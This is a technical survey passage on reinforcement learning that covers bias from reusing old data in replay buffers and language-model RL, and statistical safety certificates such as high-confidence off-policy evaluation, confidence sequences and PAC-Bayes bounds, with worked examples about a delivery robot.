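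The age of the data affects the bound through the term with Z₂. If the buffer holds data from the latest B iterations, this term contains (B − 1)/2 + t + 1 step sizes on average. With t = 2, the average is 27.5 for B = 50 and 202.5 for B = 400.

A larger buffer can still reduce the variance of the gradient. If the estimates from m stored policies each have variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

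$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.2, using 50 policies instead of one reduces the variance by 78%, to 0.216σ². Going from 50 to 400 reduces it only to 0.202σ², while the Z₂ term becomes seven times as large. The best buffer size therefore depends on how strongly the estimates are correlated and how quickly the policy changes.

If the step size decreases as k^(−r), with r between 0 and 1, the bound on the gradient's bias approaches zero as long as the buffer grows more slowly than k^r. Policies change less and less, so even the oldest one in the buffer becomes similar to the current one. With a constant step size, the bound does not approach zero. Because the bound is an upper limit with unknown constants, an engineer can't use it to calculate the bias of a particular robot's gradient.

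### Choosing which old data to reuse

Zheng and colleagues use this analysis in an algorithm called PG-VRER, which reuses data from an old policy only if the resulting gradient estimate has at most c times the variance of an estimate from fresh data, where c is slightly above 1. If ρ̄ is the average absolute correlation over all pairs of selected estimates, including each estimate with itself, the variance of their average is at most cρ̄ times the variance with fresh data alone. For example, fifty estimates with pairwise correlations of 0.2 have ρ̄ = 0.216, so with c = 1.05 the variance is at most 0.23 times the variance with fresh data alone.

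Checking every stored policy this way is expensive, so the experiments use an approximation based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The algorithm accepts an old policy if its average divergence from the current one is at most

$$\ln\left(1+(c-1)\frac{\zeta}{\zeta+1}\right)$$

where ζ is the variance of the fresh gradient estimate divided by its squared mean. When fresh estimates are noisy, ζ is large and the algorithm accepts more old data. Suppose ζ is 1, c is 1.05, and the current policy turns left or right with equal probability everywhere. An old policy with the same probabilities in every state then qualifies if it turned left between 39% and 61% of the time.

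The researchers added this rule to three standard policy-gradient algorithms, PPO, TRPO and A2C. They tested them on CartPole, a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper), an inverted pendulum and the moon landing. These are the average rewards over the last 10,000 steps of training, from five runs each:

| Task | PPO | PPO with reuse | TRPO | TRPO with reuse | A2C | A2C with reuse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
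| CartPole | 328 | 468 | 489 | 494 | 197 | 411 |
| Hopper | 136 | 169 | 701 | 864 | 48 | 81 |
| Inverted pendulum | 977 | 996 | 916 | 963 | 159 | 737 |
| Moon landing | 224 | 256 | 139 | 184 | −222 | −187 |

Reusing old data improved all twelve averages, though A2C still failed at the moon-landing task. The comparison algorithms had no replay buffer, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from selecting which old data to reuse, rather than from having old data at all.

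A further experiment on CartPole varied c. With c = 1.001, PPO reused almost no old data and earned an average of 373 over a million steps. With c = 1.02 it reused data from 34% of the stored policies and earned 443, and with c = 1.6 it reused 99% and earned 411. So reusing nearly everything gave about half of the gain, and selecting which policies' data to reuse gave the rest. A2C, however, kept improving as reuse rose to 41%, its highest level in the experiment.

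The algorithms also responded differently to buffer size. PPO learned more slowly with data from 1,000 or 1,500 iterations, TRPO hardly changed, and A2C did best with the largest buffers. Part of this difference may arise because buffer size was measured in iterations, whose length varies by algorithm. In the CartPole settings, an iteration has 1,536 steps for PPO and 384 for A2C, so A2C's largest buffer held fewer steps than PPO's standard buffer of 400 iterations.

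Zheng and colleagues also measured the trade-off by comparing repeated gradient estimates with a reference gradient from a large fresh batch. A buffer of 50 iterations with a strict rule gave low bias and high variance. Larger buffers with permissive rules gave low variance, but bias made up most of the squared error. The selection rule does not prevent this bias, because it limits variance and compares the policies' actions only in states from the old data. An old policy can therefore pass even if the current policy no longer visits those states.

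### Giving rare situations equal weight

Training on uniform draws favors the states that the robot visits most, as the earlier example of the two corridors showed. This happens even if every stored transition came from the current policy. In a table, the size of an update to an entry doesn't depend on how often the robot visits that state. A network shares its weights between states, and as Daley, Hickert and Amato (2021), in *Stratified Experience Replay*, show, its expected update contains the visit frequency as a factor:

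$$d(s,a)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\mid s,a\right]\;\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

Here d(s, a) is the share of the data with state s and action a. The formula averages δ, the difference between the target and the current estimate, over the possible next states. The last factor is the direction in which changing the weights raises that estimate. Daley and colleagues call the effect of d(s, a) *multiplicity bias*.

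They attribute it to correlated training samples, but their derivation assumes an unchanging policy and an infinitely long record. Even i.i.d. draws from that record would have the same effect. Weighting by visits may be desirable if accuracy matters most where the robot spends its time.

Daley and colleagues instead pick a recorded state-action pair, each with equal probability, and then pick one of its recorded outcomes at random. On two small grid tasks, Taxi and FrozenLake, agents learned significantly faster than with uniform sampling, averaged over 100 runs. On 11 Atari games, the method improved most scores modestly. The agents visited most state-action pairs at most once, so the two sampling methods were largely the same. In Atlantis, however, nearly 20% of the stored samples were redundant after a million steps.

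Equal weighting is also risky because a pair with a single record gets as much weight as a pair with 1,000, so one lucky trip through a dangerous doorway can have a large influence. Lin's warning about replaying an action's one harmless outcome applies here too.

### Replaying bad outcomes on purpose

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, deliberately distort the replayed data to make a policy more cautious. Their Q-learning agent makes some updates from new transitions and others from memory. When it replays, it favors actions whose immediate rewards have varied a lot, and it strongly favors the worst outcomes of those actions.

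One of the two test environments is a grid where some moves give a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, an average of 20. If half of the updates for such a move come from replay, and replay always picks the loss, then 70% of the updates use the loss and the average reward becomes −40. The average turns negative when replay supplies more than a sixth of the updates.

The ordinary Q-learning agent took the short route through these moves, while the agent with biased replay took a longer route around them. The other environment has a cliff, and moves sometimes send the agent in a random direction. There, the ordinary Q-learning agent walked along the edge, while the agent with biased replay kept away from it. Two older methods for cautious learning each found a safe route in only one of the two environments.

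Szlak and Shamir prove that the Q-values converge if the replay probabilities approach fixed values and the agent keeps trying every action. The Q-values converge to those of an altered environment where bad outcomes are more common. The paper's formula for the altered probabilities omits how often the agent visits each state and action, although that frequency also affects the share of updates that come from replay.

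"Safe" here means avoiding actions with highly variable rewards. The paper shows the learned routes but gives no upper bound on the probability of falling off the cliff. The learned values can't provide one because the method is designed to underestimate the value of risky actions.

### Stale answers in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models raises the same question about old data. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *ReFlow* (2026) notes that writing long answers often takes most of the computing time, which is a reason to make several updates with each batch. After the first update, the answers come from an outdated policy.

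*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tests this with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with about eight billion parameters. The experimenters made 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch of answers. After 1,600 total updates, average accuracy was lower with 16 updates per batch than with 4 for all three training algorithms, with or without the paper's correction for stale data.

The correction checks whether each token, a word or part of a word, is consistent with the current policy. Even with 16 updates per batch, 80–95% of tokens passed during the first 400 updates. But at those rates, a 1,000-token answer contains on average 50 to 200 that fail. Most tokens can therefore pass even if hardly any answer passes in full.

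The algorithm also affects how much staleness training tolerates. A common one, GRPO, compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same problem. *BAPO* (2025) finds that as GRPO's data get older, training becomes less stable and the model's outputs lose variety faster. GRPO usually limits the ratio between a token's current and old probabilities to 0.8–1.2. According to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), this limit blocks much of the useful information in stale answers, and widening the range to 0–5 restored strong early learning. The paper traces the instability to certain updates that make outputs less likely after the current model has moved away from the old one.

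*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) reports largely stable training with 24 updates on the same batch. It used a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The method's importance weights compare the old policy with a fixed target distribution, so they don't grow as the current policy changes. This result does not show that GRPO could also make 24 updates.

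In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) keep a replay buffer but discard answers older than a set limit. Each batch contains all the new answers plus some stored ones, much as Zhang and Sutton always included the latest transition. The method outperformed both GRPO and simple replay on five mathematics benchmarks with three sizes of Qwen3 model.

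These limits are tiny compared with the age of DQN's oldest data, which come from a policy 250,000 updates old. Yoo and colleagues point out that a language model's policy changes quickly with each update. DQN's one-step targets also remain unbiased when the data come from old behaviour policies, whereas policy-gradient estimates depend on which states and actions the current policy produces.

### Useful updates and valid bounds

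Training can succeed with biased gradient estimates because an update only has to point in roughly the right direction. If the bias is smaller than the true gradient, a small enough step along the average estimate still increases the expected return. Noise from individual batches averages out over many updates.

The *coverage* of a confidence bound, the probability that the bound holds, is much more sensitive to bias. Suppose the robot's stored trips come from an older, slower policy that collided on 10% of trips by the east route and 20% by the west route. At the robot's current speed, the rates are 12% and 22%. An algorithm that learns from the old trips correctly chooses the east route.

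Now suppose an analyst uses the same trips to compute an upper bound on the current collision rate of the east route. The usual approximate 95% bound is the recorded rate plus 1.645 standard errors. Even if the trips are independent and nobody used them to choose a policy, the coverage falls as the number of trips grows:

| Stored trips by the east route | Probability that the bound is at least 12% |
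|---:|---:|
| 225 | about 75% |
| 900 | about 39% |
| 3,600 | about 1% |

With more data, the algorithm chooses routes more reliably, but the margin narrows around 10%, which is the wrong collision rate. Adaptive data collection, as in the previous section, could add further bias. To restore the 95% guarantee, the analyst would have to widen the margin by an upper limit on the difference between the old and current collision rates. A rising learning curve doesn't provide that limit, and neither do low gradient variance or weak dependence within training batches.

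## Safety bounds for a new policy from logged trajectories

Old trips can still support a valid bound on a new policy if the log contains whole trajectories and the probability with which the robot chose each recorded action. An analyst can then reweight the trips to match the new policy, even if the robot has never used that policy. This approach is called high-confidence off-policy evaluation. It emerged around 2015, and *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as "relatively underdeveloped".

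### Weighting whole trips

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute a floor on the expected return of a target policy π from trips that other policies made. They first rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Each trajectory then gets an *importance-weighted return*, its return R multiplied by its importance weight:

$$X = R\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

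where β is the behaviour policy that made the trip. The probability of a whole trajectory also depends on how the building responds to each action, but that part is the same under both policies and cancels in the ratio. The analyst therefore needs no model of the building. Summing over all possible trajectories τ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[X]=\sum_{\tau}P_{\beta}(\tau)\,\frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\beta}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_{\tau}P_{\pi}(\tau)\,R(\tau)=\rho(\pi)$$

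where ρ(π) is the expected return of the target policy.

Suppose the robot chooses between the east and west corridors once per trip. Let R be 1 for a trip without a collision and 0 otherwise. In the east corridor 95% of trips are collision-free, and in the west corridor 80%. The target policy goes east on 80% of trips, so its true share of collision-free trips is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.92. The log contains trips by policy A, which goes east on 50% of trips, and policy B, which goes east on 20%.

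| Outcome | Weighted return under A | Weighted return under B |
|---|---:|---:|
| East, no collision | 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 | 0.8/0.2 = 4 |
| West, no collision | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |
| Collision | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The two columns have different distributions but the same mean, so the analyst can pool trips from both policies. Without weights, the expected share of collision-free trips would be 87.5% for A and 83% for B.

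Hoeffding's inequality does not require identical distributions, but its margin is proportional to the range of the values. If X lies between 0 and b, the margin is

$$\varepsilon=b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 independent trips and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.020 for A, where b is 1.6, and 0.049 for B, where b is 4. The target policy's true collision rate is 8%. If the weighted average is 0.92, the upper bound on that rate is 10.0% with A's trips and 12.9% with B's.

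Weighting the collision-free trips rather than the collisions matters when the log lacks routes that the target policy would take. Suppose the target policy would take a tunnel on 30% of its trips, but neither A nor B ever entered it. The weighted share of collision-free trips then has an expected value of at most 0.7, so the floor is too pessimistic but still valid. Weighting collisions instead would leave out every collision in the tunnel, and a ceiling computed that way could be far too low.

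### Long trips and rare, very large weights

The range b grows quickly with the number of decisions. If a trip had 20 choices like the one above, the largest weight under policy A would be 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 trips would then be 148, for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1.

Thomas and colleagues encountered this problem in Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With 20-step trajectories, the largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but among 100,000 recorded trajectories the largest was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

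Their solution is to cap each weighted return at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the mean, so a floor on the capped mean is also a floor on the true one. If Ȳ and V are the average and variance of the capped values, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\rho(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The bound no longer depends on the largest possible weighted return. A threshold that is too low removes too much of the mean, but raising it makes the last term larger. The theorem requires the threshold to be chosen independently of the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a twentieth of the trajectories and compute the lower bound from the rest. In Mountain Car, the best threshold was around 100, which makes the last term about 0.009.

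| Method | 95% floor on the expected return in Mountain Car |
|---|---:|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein (uses the variance, no cap) | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Capped returns | 0.154 |

Anderson's bound does reasonably well because it depends on the largest observed value rather than the largest possible one. But it requires identically distributed data, so it applies only when a single behaviour policy generated all the trajectories. The capped bound requires the trajectories to be independent and their values to have the same mean.

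Capping the weights doesn't add information, and long trips are still hard to use even when the two policies are nearly the same. Suppose the delivery robot has four actions and picks one at random 10% of the time, as a DQN agent might, so it takes the action it rates highest with probability 0.925 at each step. An engineer wants to certify the same network with exploration switched off. Any trip in which the robot took a different action at least once gets a weight of zero, which leaves only 0.925⁶⁰, or 0.9%, of 60-step trips. Out of 10,000 trips, about 93 count, each with a weight of about 107.

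### Why single transitions are not enough

A replay buffer usually stores transitions without recording which trajectory each came from. Weighting each transition by the ratio for its own action, π(a|s)/β(a|s), and averaging over the buffer corrects the mix of actions in each state but not the mix of states. The policy-gradient weights in the previous section have the same limitation.

Each trip in the example can be split into two steps. The robot first chooses a corridor and then drives along it, which is where collisions happen. Policy B and the target policy drive in the same way, so the ratio for every second step is 1. The average over the second steps is therefore B's own collision rate, 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%, although the target policy collides on 8% of trips. This average omits the ratio for the choice of corridor, which is 4 for east and 0.25 for west. Multiplying by that ratio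 gives the correct 8%. If the two policies swapped roles, single-step weights would underestimate the collision rate, giving 8% instead of 17%.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, use weights of this cumulative kind. They multiply the reward at step t by the ratios of all actions up to and including that step:

$$\hat\rho=\sum_{t}\left(\prod_{l=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_l\mid s_l)}{\beta(a_l\mid s_l)}\right)\gamma^{t}r_t$$

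To compute the bound, a replay buffer must keep each trajectory complete and in order, along with its action probabilities. An ordinary buffer often overwrites the beginning of a trajectory while still holding the end. This doesn't affect one-step Q-learning, which doesn't need the history.

### Behaviour policies that respond to earlier trips

The capped bound assumes independent trips, which a learning robot does not produce. But the weights still give the right mean if the algorithm chooses each behaviour policy after seeing all earlier trips. Let 𝓗ᵢ₋₁ be the record of the first i − 1 trips. Given that record, the behaviour policy βᵢ for the next trip is simply a known policy, so the same calculation as before gives

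$$\mathbb{E}\left[X_i\mid\mathcal{H}_{i-1}\right]=\rho(\pi)$$

This holds if the engineer fixed the target policy beforehand, if βᵢ gives a nonzero probability to every action the target policy might take, and if each trip starts afresh in an unchanged building. Suppose the robot switches from policy A to policy B after a collision. The next weighted return can then be 0, 0.25 or 4 instead of 0, 0.4 or 1.6, but its expected value is still 0.92.

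The running total of the errors Xᵢ − ρ(π) is therefore a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. In the earlier bandit example, the plain average for one route was biased because the number of trips in the denominator depended on the results. Here the denominator is the total number of trips, which can be fixed in advance.

*Azuma's inequality* extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales with bounded steps. For weighted returns between 0 and b, it gives the same margin as the formula above, provided b is an upper bound under every behaviour policy the algorithm might use. With b = 4 and 10,000 trips, the margin is 0.049 however the algorithm alternates between A and B. So if the target policy is fixed in advance, adaptive collection widens the margin only when it requires a larger b.

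### Looking at the results before the end

Azuma's inequality in this form applies only when the number of trips is fixed in advance. An engineer may check the floor after 1,000 trips, find it slightly too low and collect more. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, point out that recalculating an ordinary confidence interval at the larger sample size invalidates its guarantee. Each additional check gives the engineer another chance to stop when the floor is high only by luck.

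A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each trip, that all contain the true value at the same time with a stated probability:

$$P\left(\rho(\pi)\in[L_n,U_n]\ \text{for every } n\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

An engineer can check it after every trip and stop whenever the floor is high enough.

Karampatziakis and colleagues explain their construction as a series of bets. In a simplified version, a sceptic who doubts that the target policy's expected return is v starts with a capital of 1. Before each trip, the sceptic chooses a stake λᵢ on the basis of earlier trips only. The trip then multiplies the capital by

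$$1+\lambda_i\,(X_i-v)$$

with λᵢ small enough that the capital can't become negative. If v is the true value, the bets are fair and the capital is a nonnegative martingale. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The confidence sequence consists of all values of v against which the sceptic has not yet reached that level.

Suppose the sceptic uses policy A's trips to bet against v = 0.8 with a constant stake of 0.25. A collision-free trip multiplies the capital by 1.2 if it goes through the east corridor and by 0.9 if it goes through the west corridor, while a collision multiplies it by 0.8. Since the true value is 0.92, the capital grows by about 1.7% per trip in the long run and typically reaches 20 after roughly 180 trips. Reaching 20 rules out 0.8 with 95% confidence, and all lower values too, because the same bets would have earned more against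 them. If the true value were 0.8, the capital would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the engineer waited.

Karampatziakis and colleagues use a confidence sequence for *gated deployment*. The old policy keeps running and collecting data until the confidence sequence shows that the new policy is better, and then the new policy takes over. Karampatziakis and colleagues assume i.i.d. data from one fixed behaviour policy. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removes that assumption and allows a learning algorithm to update the behaviour policy after every round.

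Their bounds also don't need an upper limit on the weights, because the width of the bounds depends on the variance in the data. In an example from the paper, a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Nearly all weights are at most 5, but the largest possible weight is 1,000, so a bound that scaled with the largest weight would be needlessly wide.

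These results concern contextual bandits, in which each round has a single decision and earlier actions do not affect the next situation. The betting argument requires only nonnegative values with the right mean given the past, so it also applies to the weighted returns of complete trajectories that each start afresh, although the weights may again be very large.

The method does not cover some learning algorithms. UCB chooses each action deterministically given the past, so most alternatives have probability zero. Thompson sampling qualifies in principle, but the method requires calculating the probability of each action.

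### Choosing the policy on the same trips

The martingale argument fails if the analyst used the same trips to choose the target policy, because the policy then depends on trip i and later trips, and is not known given only the first i − 1. This mistake is easy to make with a log, because an analyst can evaluate any number of policies on it without running them. A search will favor policies whose weights happen to emphasize lucky trips, much as the earlier choice among ten routes favored one without recorded collisions.

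Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), describes an attempt to pick the policy with the highest lower bound on performance and then test it on the same data. In preliminary experiments, the error rates were "significantly too large".

The proof in a later paper, *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020), has the same flaw. The paper's algorithm updates a policy after every round, computes a lower confidence bound on its performance from the same log used to train it, and deploys it if that bound exceeds the upper confidence bound for the current policy. According to the theorem, the probability of not deploying a worse policy "at any time t" is at least 1 − 2δ, which is 90% for the paper's choice of δ. The proof applies bounds meant for a fixed policy to one fitted to the same data. Even without that problem, it would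 cover only a single test, whereas the algorithm tests after every round.

Jagerman and colleagues saw no unsafe deployments in their experiments on text classification and document ranking. This is weak support for the proof, because a version of the algorithm that compared plain averages without confidence bounds was also safe in every experiment.

### Missing action probabilities

Weights also fail if the log lacks the true action probabilities. Suppose policy A went east with probability 0.5, but the analyst assumes 0.45. The weights become 1.78 and 0.36 instead of 1.6 and 0.4, and the expected weighted share of collision-free trips rises from 92% to 99%. The estimated collision rate is then 1% instead of 8%, and more data would make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate. Such errors multiply on longer trips. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimated probabilities can introduce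 bias and lead to more safety violations.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes an alternative that doesn't need the probabilities. For the robot, the analyst would compute a separate confidence sequence for each corridor and average the two in the proportions of the target policy. The analyst has to divide the permitted error between the corridors, and the algorithm has to keep using both corridors. According to the paper, direct weighting can be much more efficient when the probabilities are known.

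### The 2015 algorithm and its erratum

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) applies these bounds to the search for a better policy. The user specifies a minimum return and a probability δ, and the algorithm outputs a policy whose return is below that minimum with probability at most δ.

The algorithm puts a fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses the training set to choose a single candidate policy, preferring policies that it predicts will pass the test. It then computes the candidate's floor from the test set and returns the policy only if the floor is high enough. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. Because the search doesn't use the test set, the test remains valid however badly the search overfits the training data.

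The paper computes the floor in three ways. The capped bound gives a real guarantee. Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, give higher floors with less data, but they rely on approximations, so the paper calls them only "semi-safe". In Mountain Car, the capped bound needed 900 trajectories to produce an improvement, or 400 with a search that guarded against overfitting.

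An incremental version, Daedalus, repeats the procedure in rounds. Each round, it runs the most promising policy accepted so far, splits the new trajectories between the training and test sets, and tests a new candidate. It empties the test set each time it accepts a policy.

In each round, the probability of accepting a bad policy is at most δ. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most min{1, 2δ}, which is 0.10 for δ = 0.05, however many rounds there are. Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to min{1, kδ} in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, though his September 2015 dissertation already had the correct formula. For δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 0.50 after ten rounds and 1 from twenty rounds on, where it no longer guarantees anything.

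The corrected bound follows from Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. It needs no independence and allows for the worst case, in which errors never coincide. If ten errors of probability 0.05 always happened together, the total would be 0.05. If they were independent, it would be

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 0.40$$

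Thomas left open whether this lower figure, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, holds for Daedalus, because all rounds use the same growing training set.

Daedalus empties its test set only after accepting a policy. After a rejection, it tests the next candidate partly on the same trips, so the 0.40 can't be derived simply by multiplying the rounds' conditional probabilities of success. That derivation would work if every round tested its candidate on entirely new trips, even if the rounds shared training data, because the error probability in each round would then be at most δ given everything that came before.

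An engineer who wants an overall error probability of 5% over ten planned rounds can run each test with δ = 0.005. In Hoeffding's formula, this margin is only a third wider than with δ = 0.05, because the margin depends on the square root of ln(1/δ).

The experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test set. Old test results then influence which policy collects the next training data, and therefore which candidate is chosen next. Because the algorithm tests that candidate partly on the same old trips, the weighted returns may now be biased. Thomas and colleagues recommended the variant anyway, because they expected this influence to be small compared with how conservative the capped bound is. They measured no errors in a grid world and a digital marketing simulation, and error rates below 0.6% in Mountain Car, against the permitted 5%. These rates cover only three tasks,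 and the proof applies to Daedalus2 only until it first changes policy.

### Environments that change

All bounds for a fixed return assume that the building stays the same. If its corridors get busier every month, even perfectly weighted trips reflect only past conditions. Chandak and colleagues therefore forecast a policy's future return and put a confidence interval around the forecast.

They first show that a limit on how fast the environment changes does little to bound the change in a policy's return. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the transition probabilities for each state and action may change by a total of 0.01 from one episode to the next. Their bound, which is attainable in some cases, then allows a policy's expected return to change by 99, although the return must lie between −100 and 100. They instead assume that each policy's return follows a smooth trend,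 as it might when a robot's battery slowly wears out. Sudden damage or a sensor upgrade would violate this assumption. They also assume that the robot's actions don't cause the change.

The SPIN algorithm computes a weighted return for every past episode and fits a curve to these values over time. It estimates the uncertainty of the forecast with a *wild bootstrap*, which repeatedly flips the signs of the curve's errors at random and refits the curve. SPIN replaces the known safe policy only if the lower bound on the candidate policy's future return is above the upper bound on the safe policy's.

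The table compares SPIN with a similar method that ignores change, on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests vary with the seasons. It gives the percentage of cases in which each method's policy was worse than the safe one. The target was 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Same kind of test, assuming no change | No safety test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 19.8 | 37.6 |
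| 2 | 6.4 | 15.3 | 40.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 38.6 |

The method that ignores change did worst when change was slow. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change makes the data noisier, which widens the intervals, so the method keeps the safe policy more often. When change is slow, the intervals stay narrow but are centred on an outdated value.

SPIN slightly exceeded its target at the two higher speeds. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many episodes, and the proof in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs (Supplementary Material)* requires independent trajectories. SPIN's trajectories aren't independent, because the result of each safety test determines which policy collects the next data. Like Daedalus2, SPIN also reuses old test data. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse is a subtle source of error, but argue that in their experiments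 it can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming that the environment doesn't change.

### Using all the data to choose and to evaluate

Setting data aside for a test makes small differences between policies harder to detect. Correcting for every candidate policy instead loosens the safety bounds when there are thousands of candidates. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole data set both to choose a policy and to evaluate it, and makes the choice slightly random to limit the error this reuse causes.

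The selection has to be *ε-stable*: replacing any one observation may change the probability of any selection by a factor of at most e^ε. To achieve this, SNPL adds random noise to each policy's floor and to the threshold it must exceed, and keeps a small number of policies that pass. A lucky observation then has little influence on which policies remain. SNPL recomputes their floors without noise but with a stricter error probability. For an overall error probability α and n observations, the stricter value is

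$$\alpha'=(\alpha-\delta)\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}\right)$$

where δ is any number between 0 and α, chosen to make α′ as large as possible. In the experiments, α was 0.1 and ε was 0.1/√n, which gives an α′ of about 0.081. The correction for reusing the data is therefore small, because the selection depends so little on any single observation.

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL with 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 observations from a technology company that wanted to text only users who would respond. A new policy had to retain at least as many users as the existing one and could raise costs by at most half. SNPL kept no more than ten policies for the final test, so its margins could be roughly 30% narrower than with a correction for all 2,949. It found an acceptable policy up to 300% more often than the other methods. Neither SNPL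 nor the full correction returned a policy that broke the limits.

SNPL does not need a separate test set. Its guarantee covers a finite set of policies and i.i.d. observations of single decisions with known action probabilities, so it does not cover a log from a learning robot that chose its behaviour policies in response to earlier trips.

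## Performance certificates computed from fresh episodes

An analyst with only a log must reweight old trips to evaluate a new policy. If the robot can safely run the new policy, freezing that policy and recording fresh trips is simpler. These trips are i.i.d. if each one starts afresh in an unchanged building. Recent work on deep reinforcement learning uses *PAC-Bayes* bounds to compute performance certificates from such trips. The bounds remain valid when an engineer uses the same trips to choose among many policies.

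### How a PAC-Bayes bound works

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that an estimate is within some margin of the truth with high probability. The "Bayes" part refers to two probability distributions over policies. The engineer chooses the *prior* μ without looking at the certification data, and the *posterior* ρ after seeing them. Unlike in Bayesian statistics, the posterior can be any distribution, and the bound holds even if the prior was a bad guess. A bad guess only widens the margin, which grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

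$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[\ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\mu(\theta)}\right]$$

The divergence penalty depends on how far the data narrow the choice of policy. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,000 candidate policies. A posterior that puts all its weight on the policy that looks best has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9. If it spreads its weight evenly over the best 100, the divergence is 2.3, and if it stays equal to the prior, the divergence is zero.

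To see why the bound allows any posterior, let Δ(θ) be the difference between policy θ's true expected return and its estimate. Choose a scale s large enough that, for each policy, the expected value of exp(Δ²/s²) over random data sets is at most √2. A general inequality then links the two distributions:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[\Delta(\theta)^2]}{s^2}\le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)+\ln \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\left[e^{\Delta(\theta)^2/s^2}\right]$$

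The prior does not depend on the data, so the average inside the logarithm also has an expected value of at most √2. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds √2/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise, the average error under the posterior is at most

$$s\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)+\ln(\sqrt2/\delta)}$$

Whether the average exceeds √2/δ has nothing to do with the posterior, so the margin holds for all posteriors at once.

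### Correlated steps and the mixing time

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, extend this argument to trajectories with correlated steps. One behaviour policy makes T trajectories of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and R_max. Importance weights convert their returns into an estimate V̂ for any other policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true expected discounted return V then satisfies

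$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[V]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\hat V]-\sqrt{\frac{R_{\max}^2(1-\gamma^{2H})}{T(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\right)}$$

The fraction measures how much individual steps can change the estimate. Changing the reward at step h moves the average return by at most γ^(h−1)R_max/T, and the fraction is the sum of the squares of these bounds.

The factor τ is a scaled mixing time. Let t(ε) be the number of steps after which the probability of any event differs by at most ε between any two starting states. Then τ is the smallest value of

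$$t(\varepsilon)\left(\frac{2-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

over all ε from 0 up to 1. Even for independent steps this gives 4. If the robot's situation persists each second with probability 0.9, as in the earlier example, the smallest value is about 59, at t = 6.

With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, long episodes, 1,000 trajectories, a divergence of 5 and δ = 0.05, the margins are:

| τ | Margin |
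|---|---:|
| 1 (reference value for independent data) | 0.65 |
| 4 (smallest value the definition allows) | 1.3 |
| 59 (situation persists with probability 0.9) | 5.0 |
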